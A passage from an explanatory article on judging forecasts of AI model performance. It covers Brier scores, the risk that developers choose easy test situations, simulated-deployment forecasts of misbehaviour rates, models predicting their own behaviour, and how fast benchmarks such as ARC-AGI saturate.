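| Plan a factory move | 10% | Failure | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.182** | **0.24** |

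The company beats the rule despite one bad miss, although five tasks are far too few to rule out luck.

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. If a forecaster believes the chance of success is p and states f, the expected score is:

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term on the right depends on f, and it is zero when f equals p. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening expects a score of 0.21 if they forecast 70% and 0.30 if they forecast 100%.

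A regulator might want to penalize underestimates more heavily than overestimates, because underestimating a dangerous ability can do more harm. Chan warns that this would encourage companies to exaggerate. For example, if errors counted double whenever the model succeeded, a company that believed the chance of success was 50% would get its best expected score by saying 67%. Chan suggests that the regulator could also grade the reasoning behind each forecast or look for consistent exaggeration.

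### Who chooses the new situations

A predictor can look excellent if the questions are easy. Suppose a model solves 95% of the new tasks and the company forecasts a 95% chance of success on every one. The company's Brier score is 0.0475, far better than the 0.182 above, although its forecasts don't distinguish between any two tasks. Comparing them with a simple rule, always forecasting the average success rate, reveals this because the rule also scores 0.0475.

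The comparison doesn't help if the "new" situations are only slight variations on the old ones, because a company can then beat a constant forecast by knowing the old results in detail. Its success is no evidence that it can predict results in less similar situations. Companies would have an incentive to choose slight variations, while a regulator may lack the expertise to choose better situations. Chan leaves open who should run prediction evaluations. He also doubts that they are always worth the effort, because a developer could instead run a wider range of ordinary tests.

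A recent trial shows how much the choice of questions matters. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) forecast which brands a chatbot would mention, and fixed those forecasts hours to weeks before checking them. The main method met the standard for passing in all four rounds, which was to beat three simple baselines on both the Brier score and a second measure. But the forecasts relied on mention rates from earlier answers, so their success mainly shows that those rates were stable for a few weeks.

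OpenAI ran the closest trial to Chan's proposal. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), researchers used an unreleased model to replay users' past conversations, counted how often it misbehaved, and used the counts to forecast how common each kind of misbehaviour would be after release. For GPT-5.4, they made the forecasts without knowing the outcome. Across 60 comparisons covering three models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

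That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because even a forecaster who knows nothing about the new model can get a high one if some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. It is harder to beat the assumption that nothing will change from the previous model. The simulation did so on 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The simulation is therefore most useful for detecting large changes, which are the ones a safety team most needs to know about.

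Outsiders don't have a company's private conversations, but they can use public ones. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reports that rates measured on WildChat, a public collection of chats, were usually within a factor of about 11 of the real rates. A forecast of one bad answer in 10,000 could then mean a real rate anywhere from about one in 900 to one in 110,000. That may be precise enough to tell common problems from very rare ones, but not to set a limit.

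Researchers have also asked models to predict their own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares these predictions with a consensus across models, because a prediction that would fit any model shows no self-knowledge. It also estimates the best score that measurement noise allows, so that predictors aren't penalised for failing to predict noise. It concludes that what models say about themselves is generic.

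### What each design can certify, and for how long

These designs support different claims, and the evidence for each claim expires in its own way:

| Design | What a good result supports | What ends its usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Secret items | The model can solve items of this kind without having memorised them | Leaks, or many rounds of feedback |
| Renewed items | The same, for models trained before the items appeared | The next round of training |
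| A new rule in every task | The model can work out unfamiliar rules in this format | Enough practice on the format |
| Prediction evaluation | The forecaster can predict this kind of model in this kind of situation | A new kind of model or situation |

Tests of the third kind now stay difficult for less time. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 took more than four years to rise from 20% to 88%. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3% to 95% in 16 months, and those on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 62.7% in less than six. Designers can introduce another format, as ARC Prize plans to do, but scores on the old format give little indication of how well models will do at first on the new one.

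A prediction evaluation also uses up its questions, since nobody can forecast a result that is already known. But the forecaster's record lasts and can grow over many models. A company whose forecasts have beaten simple baselines for five releases in a row has given some reason to trust its sixth forecast, provided the sixth model isn't the first of a new kind. An employer could build a similar record by setting aside unpublished assignments, writing down a probability of success for each before every new model attempts them, and replacing the assignments as they become familiar.
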